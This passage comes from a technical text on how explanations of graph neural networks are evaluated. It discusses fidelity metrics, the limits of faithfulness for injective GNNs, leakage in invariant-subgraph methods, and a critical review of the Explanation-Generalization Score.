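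They propose removing a fixed number of edges instead. Removing a single edge always hits an important one in the two-edge explanation, but only 10 per cent of the time in the 20-edge explanation. They tested this on GSAT by keeping either the top 30 or the top 90 per cent of its edges. Robust Fidelity+ was 18 for the smaller explanations and 21 for the larger ones, while the new score was 54 for the smaller and 34 for the larger. To make graphs comparable, the number of removals should depend on the average graph size in the dataset, not the size of each graph.

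Even a perfect faithfulness score does not guarantee a useful explanation. Some GNNs are injective, meaning that different inputs always produce different internal results. Azzolin and colleagues prove that a perfectly faithful explanation of an ordinary injective GNN is uninformative, because every edge that can reach the output has some effect, however small, and must be included. By the strict definition, none of those edges is spurious for the model, so in practice a researcher has to decide how small an effect is negligible.

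### The right subgraph in a model that is not invariant

Azzolin and colleagues also argue that faithfulness matters for generalisation. Methods that look for an invariant subgraph, such as DIR and CIGA, assume that a model that extracts the right subgraph no longer depends on the rest of the graph. But if the explanation isn't faithful, the rest can still influence the prediction.

For example, suppose an extractor gives every House edge a score of 0.95 if the base is a Ladder and 0.90 if it is a Tree, and gives all base edges 0.05. Edge AUC is 1 for both graphs, but the classifier can infer the type of base from the House scores alone and may use that type to predict the label. Information can also leak through the node features, because some models give the classifier features that the extractor computed from the whole graph.

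This could explain why GSAT with PNA became less accurate on Spurious-Motif as the bias grew, even though its edge AUC rose. It also means that a high edge AUC and a correct causal subgraph do not guarantee an invariant prediction. Testing invariance directly requires changing the rest of the graph and checking whether the model's output changes.

### Judging an explanation by how well it generalises

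If a GNN does learn to rely on the causal subgraph, it should remain accurate when other features of the data change. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use this idea to judge post-hoc explainers without a list of correct edges. Their Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) works as follows:

1. Divide the dataset into four parts by a property such as molecular weight. Train a GNN on one part and run an explainer on it.
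2. Find the most common connected pattern among the parts of the graphs that the explainer rates highly. Mark all nodes outside this pattern as irrelevant.
3. Train a new GNN with a penalty on its sensitivity to the irrelevant nodes, much as XIGL does with an expert's markings.
4. Test the new GNN on the other three parts and compare it with a GNN trained without the penalty.

The score is the relative gain in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class:

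$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{accuracy with guidance} - \text{accuracy without}}{\text{accuracy without}} \times 100\%$$

An increase from 60 to 66 per cent gives an EGS of 10 per cent. Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models on two synthetic and two molecular datasets, using four types of GNN and eight explainers.

They first replaced the explainers' patterns with ground-truth explanations, to check that good guidance helps. With GAT as the network, all 32 scores in their main comparison were positive, ranging from 0.01 per cent to 10.58 per cent. The highest was on a dataset whose label depends on triangles, and MUTAG reached 10.35 per cent. However, each score is the *largest* gain over the three test parts. If guidance had no effect and the three differences were independent noise, the largest would still be positive seven times out of eight. The smallest gains are therefore weak evidence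 that guidance helps, though chance is a less likely explanation for gains of around 10 per cent.

The results also depended on the network. On Fluoride Carbonyl, the other molecular dataset, guidance from expert annotations made GIN less accurate for two of the four training parts. A low score can therefore result from a poor match between the guidance and the network rather than a poor explanation.

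On MUTAG, most explainers scored above zero but well below the ground truth. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each feature by the output's sensitivity to it, had negative scores for two parts. On the triangle dataset, many explainers scored exactly zero because their most common pattern was a path of three nodes. Such a path matches almost anywhere, so the procedure marked no nodes as irrelevant and the new GNN was trained in the same way as the old one. These zeros result more from how Zhang and colleagues summarised the explanations than from the explainers themselves. The summary also keeps only one pattern per explainer for each dataset, so EGS can't be used to check whether the explanation of an individual molecule is right.

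EGS measures whether edges are spurious for the task. Like GInX-Eval, it trains a different GNN from the one being explained, so an explainer that correctly shows that a GNN relies on the Ladder can score lower than one that wrongly highlights the House.

Even as a measure of the task, EGS works only if the shift breaks the correlation between the shortcut and the label. If molecules with chlorine are more often labelled mutagenic at every molecular weight, dividing the data by weight preserves that correlation. A GNN guided towards chlorine could then generalise well to all four parts, and an explainer that highlighted chlorine could get a positive score.
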